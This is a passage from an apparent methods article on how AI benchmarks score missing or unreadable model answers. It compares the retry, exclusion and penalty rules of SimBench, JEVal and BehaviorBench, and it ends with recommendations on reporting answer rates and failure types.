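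Qwen's actual average for proportions was 0.55, which gives a range of 0.31 to 0.75. For the mean and standard deviation, with 12 scenarios missing, the range is 0.34 to 0.42. For repeated sampling, with none missing, the average is 0.63. The range for proportions contains both the range for the mean and standard deviation and the average for repeated sampling, so we can't tell from the bounds alone which of the three methods suits Qwen best.

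Qwen almost certainly does better with the mean and standard deviation than with proportions, despite the missing scenarios. Even if the mean-plus-SD method had scored the worst possible TVD of 1 on all 12 of its missing scenarios, proportions would have needed to average 0.26 or less on their 63 to match it. That is less than half the 0.55 they averaged on the scenarios Qwen answered. The lead of proportions over repeated sampling by TVD is less certain, since it would disappear if proportions averaged more than 0.73 on the missing scenarios.

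By EMD, proportions do worse than repeated sampling even allowing for the unanswered scenarios. With proportions, Qwen scored 1.92 on the scenarios it answered, compared with 1.16 for repeated sampling on all 144. To match repeated sampling, it would have needed to average 0.18 on the unanswered ones, well below GPT-5's best average with any method, 0.61.

The same calculation works for any score with a worst possible value, such as the Brier score. It doesn't work for the interval scores used with unknown quantities, which have no upper limit, so a single missing interval could be arbitrarily bad.

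### Three benchmarks, three rules

In SimBench, Hu and colleagues retry failed questions so that no answers are missing. They first ask at a temperature of 0, and if software can't read the reply, they raise the temperature to 1 and retry up to five times. They also rescale any distribution that doesn't sum to 1. Every model eventually returned valid JSON for every question, which makes the scores comparable, but the final rate of 100% hides differences in reliability. A model that produces valid JSON only half of the time would still succeed at least once in five attempts 97% of the time. The distributions from retries also contain random variation that those from the first attempt don't.

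JEVal, the benchmark in *General Decision Models*, counts unusable answers as wrong when computing accuracy, which gives the lowest accuracy the model could have had with a full set of answers. It leaves them out of the ECE and the Brier score, so the three numbers in a model's row can describe different sets of questions. A model that gave no usable answers to its hardest questions would lose accuracy but could improve its Brier score, where lower is better. For example, a model with a Brier score of 0.20 on 80 questions and 0.90 on 20 hard ones would average 0.34, but its score would be 0.20 if the hard questions went unanswered.

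Unanswered questions could reverse small gaps in JEVal's table. GPT-6-Luna's Brier score was 0.297 and that of the decision model Kev-27B was 0.304. If Luna had left just 0.5% of the questions unanswered and each were given the worst possible score of 2, its average over all questions would be 0.306, behind Kev. A score of 2 on every unanswered question is an extreme assumption, but it shows that even a 99.5% answer rate doesn't guarantee the order of two models with scores this close.

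For one experiment, *General Decision Models* used matched cases instead. It compared how Jev and Qwen3.8-27B labelled the interests of social-media users, using only the 898 accounts for which every system returned valid output. The comparison is fair for those accounts, but it does not cover the accounts on which a system failed.

*BehaviorBench* penalizes missing answers. Two of the survey-trained Socrates models gave no readable answer in Push/Pull, the prisoner's dilemma. For the distribution score, each receives the worst distance any model had in that game, which is 57.0 for the opening move. The table shows how this rule affects the average EMD on opening moves (lower is better) for one of these models and DeepSeek V3.2.

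| Treatment of the missing game | Socrates-Qwen-14B-SFT | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out for both models | **13.1** | 16.7 |
| Worst observed distance | 17.9 | **16.9** |
| Fill in an even split | **12.4** | 16.9 |

DeepSeek beats Socrates overall only because Socrates is penalized for not answering Push/Pull. Socrates is clearly better on the eight games that both models answered, and it would have stayed ahead overall with any distance below 47.4 in Push/Pull. The overall result matters more to someone who needs predictions for all nine games, because they can't use a model that fails on one. The eight-game result is more useful for studying how well survey training carries over to games.

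Filling in an even split is the worst of the three rules here because it would give Socrates a good score for not answering. People chose between the two cards in a ratio of 57 to 43, so an even split has an EMD of only 7.0. Just one of the other 18 models did better.

A drawback of basing the penalty on the worst observed score is that it depends on which other models are in the benchmark. If no model had scored 57.0, the penalty would have been 54.0, and adding a very bad model could raise it. For individual predictions, *BehaviorBench* instead gives each missing answer a fixed penalty, the maximum error of 100. That is harsh in a game with two cards, where tossing a coin would give an average error of 50. The penalty raises Socrates-Qwen-14B-SFT's average error in predicting the next round from 26.8 to 35.9.

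A penalty can also look like a lack of knowledge. Both Socrates models scored 0.0% on four-option questions from the International Economics Olympiad. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the result almost certainly reflects answers in the wrong form rather than wrong answers.

### What to report

A study should report the answer rate for each model and each method, as Dillion and colleagues do, and should give the rate before and after retries. A researcher choosing a model needs the rate before retries to estimate the cost, because a model that needs three attempts per question takes three times as many calls. If the study's researchers repaired any replies, they should report the number of repaired distributions in the same table. For a combined method such as the hybrid, the table should also show how many results combine both parts.

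The reasons for failure matter because they call for different remedies. If the replies behind Qwen's 63 missing distributions had unquoted labels, a better parser would have solved the problem. If the replies left out ratings, the model may be unable to handle nine options at once. If they were refusals, rewording the scenario might help. A researcher who still has the replies can easily count the failures by type, and publishing the replies would let others check the count or apply a different rule.

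Comparisons between methods should use the scenarios that all of them answered, and each method's results on every scenario it answered should be reported too. If one method fails as often as Qwen's proportions did, limiting the comparison to scenarios that all five methods answered discards half of the data for the other four. Comparing two methods at a time keeps more of it. Dillion and colleagues compared Qwen's proportions with repeated sampling this way, on the 81 scenarios that had results for both. Proportions were worse by 0.83 points of EMD (95% interval 0.56 to 1.10) but better by 0.07 in TVD (interval 0.006 to 0.137).

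Those intervals reflect only the variation among the 81 scenarios. They don't allow for the 63 that are missing, so a study also needs the bounds for the full set, or the average score on the missing scenarios that would change its conclusion.
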